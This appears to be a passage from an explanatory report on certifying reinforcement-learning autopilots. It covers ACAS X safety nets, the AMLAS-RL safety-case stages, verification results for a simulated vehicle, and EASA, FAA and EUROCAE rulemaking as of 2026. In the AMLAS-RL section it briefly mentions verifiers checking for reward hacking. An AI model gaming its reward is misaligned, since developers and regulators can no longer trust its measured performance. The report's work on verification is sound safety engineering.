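For ACAS X, Christensen and colleagues take a simpler approach they call a *Safety Net*. They run the network on every state in the table and list the correct advisory for each state the network gets wrong. In flight, the system first checks this list and uses the network only if the state isn't on it. Together, the list and network match the original table in every entry, however poor the network is, though a poor network needs a longer list.

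They tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and were right for at least 97 per cent of the table entries. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than these test versions, so it is not yet clear whether the method could shrink them enough to fit in an aircraft's computer.

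The guarantee of "100% correct" outputs covers only the points of the grid, so the network could still give a different advisory for a state between two of them. An earlier study of Safety Nets used verification tools, including Reluplex, to cover the space between the points too. It divided the states into 304,000 boxes, but these spanned a narrower range of states than the grid because the study held both aircraft's speeds constant and covered only one value of the time to closest approach.

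"Correct" here means that the system agrees with the table. A learned autopilot has no such table, because designers who could compute the right command for every state would not need reinforcement learning. They could train a second network to imitate the policy and store the cases where the two differ, but this would only prove that the copy flies like the original, not that the original is safe.

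### A structured safety argument

No single method covers everything, so engineers combine several in a safety case, an argument that links each claim about safety to its evidence. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt an existing method for machine learning, AMLAS, to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

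1. Define what the whole system must do to be safe.
2. Turn this into requirements for the learned component.
3. Plan the training, the tests and the final verification, and justify the simulator.
4. Write the reward, train the policy and test it.
5. Have a separate team verify the policy.
6. Test it as part of the complete system.

Stage 3 assesses the simulator, as a source of training data, against the four properties that AMLAS applies to any dataset. For the example aircraft, *accuracy* would mean that the simulated aircraft responds to its elevator as the real one does, and *completeness* that the simulator includes the crosswinds and faults the aircraft may meet. *Relevance* would mean that the simulated sensors have the same noise and delays as the real ones, and *balance* that the agent practises each situation often enough. An assessor would question the balance of Marquis and Farhood's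 training, in which ailerons jammed twice as often as the rudder.

In stage 4, the developers record the reward function and any separate cost function in a log. They can train several policies with different rewards and keep the one that best meets the requirements. The reward may show whether the agent is learning, but Imrie and colleagues insist that verification check more than the reward. The verification team writes its own tests, hides them from the developers, and looks especially for dangerous situations and signs of reward hacking.

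They demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The vehicle must succeed in at least 60 per cent of its missions, collide in at most 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps per mission in unsafe zones. The verification team ran 500 random missions, and 250 more that began close to the obstacle:

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random missions | Starting near the obstacle |
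| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails when it starts near the obstacle and that the team should return to stage 3. The time spent in unsafe zones supports this conclusion, and ordinary random tests had not revealed the failure. The success rates are less conclusive. The developers' 60.2 per cent over 1,000 missions has a margin of error of 3 percentage points either way, and the 57.6 per cent over 250 missions has a margin of 6, so neither shows whether the true rate is at least 60 per cent. An average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20.

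The printed formulas contain two mistakes. The reward subtracts a penalty, but the penalty for a collision is listed as −10, so hitting the obstacle would add 10 to the vehicle's reward. The labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are also swapped, so one of the properties for automatic checking, as printed, requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of its missions. The results suggest that the software used the right signs and labels, but in a real safety case a reviewer would have to confirm this, because the argument depends on the formulas being correct.

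The example also avoids the hardest question in stage 3, which is whether the simulator can be trusted. Imrie and colleagues state that the simulator captures the vehicle perfectly, which is true only because there is no physical vehicle. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. For an aircraft, engineers would need evidence for the premises that justify trusting the simulator. AMLAS-RL specifies where that evidence belongs in the argument but not how much is enough.

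### The rules in October 2026

Neither Europe nor the United States has a finished standard for certifying a reinforcement learning autopilot. The main documents come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, which run a joint working group on machine learning.

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
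| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025 | To be added later |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published for comment 3 June 2026 | Included |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the EUROCAE and SAE standard | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Not in the first version |
| EUROCAE report on reinforcement learning and ED-324 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 | Its subject |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety | Published 2024 | No detailed rules |

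EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers, which an autopilot trained by trial and error doesn't have.

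The Concept Paper is guidance for discussion rather than law. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August, and EASA still has to consolidate the text. Earlier issues covered AI that assists people or works with them. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and *advanced automation*, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A learned autopilot supervised by a pilot would probably count as working with people, while the example aircraft would count as advanced automation if it flew with nobody watching.

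In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. It asks for evidence about the data and the learning process as well as the finished system. For reinforcement learning, this evidence would logically cover the simulator and the reward.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, wrote before Proposed Issue 03 appeared. At that time EASA intended to start with offline supervised learning and to exclude components at levels A and B. Either restriction would have ruled out a full-authority learned autopilot. EASA also did not allow a component's level to be lowered merely because it was part of a larger system, so a manufacturer could not assume that adding a safety monitor would move the policy to a less demanding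 level.

ED-324 has similar limits. Its first version will cover only frozen models from supervised learning, according to The Air Current, and only levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. They expected publication in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of the end of the year. The separate report on reinforcement learning, due six months later, is a gap analysis that should identify what the standard lacks for such systems. A standard that fills those gaps will take longer.

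A network that imitates the ACAS X table learns from examples with correct answers, so it fits the first version's limits on technique, but it doesn't fit the limits on level if a wrong advisory could be catastrophic. A manufacturer could try to bring a learned autopilot within the same limits by training a second network to copy it. But the second network's answers would come from the original autopilot, and a certification authority would have good reason to ask how anyone knew they were correct.

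The FAA has no detailed rules for certifying AI and works from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the applicant and the agency agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. The first example is a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes, which the pilot can accept or reject. The agency's first approvals will cover only "learned" AI, which no longer changes. They will exclude "learning" AI, such as the controller that learned in flight on the Cessna Citation.

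The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on how a model is developed instead of the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the installed system meets them. Sensitivity applies directly to a learned autopilot, whose commands may jitter if they change steeply with the measurements. Error is harder to define because measuring it requires a right answer to compare with the model's output. Designers could instead measure how far the aircraft strays from its path, but that depends on the aircraft and the wind as well as the policy. Even so, testing the finished model may suit reinforcement learning better than tracing its development, since engineers can test a frozen policy without knowing how training produced each weight.

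The FAA's roadmap suggests gaining early experience in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. A thousand small drones with the same frozen autopilot, each flying an hour a day, would reach 300,000 hours in ten months. If none failed, that would meet the numerical limit for major failures, at least for those drones in those flying conditions. Reaching the limit for catastrophic failures at the same pace would take more than 8,000 years.
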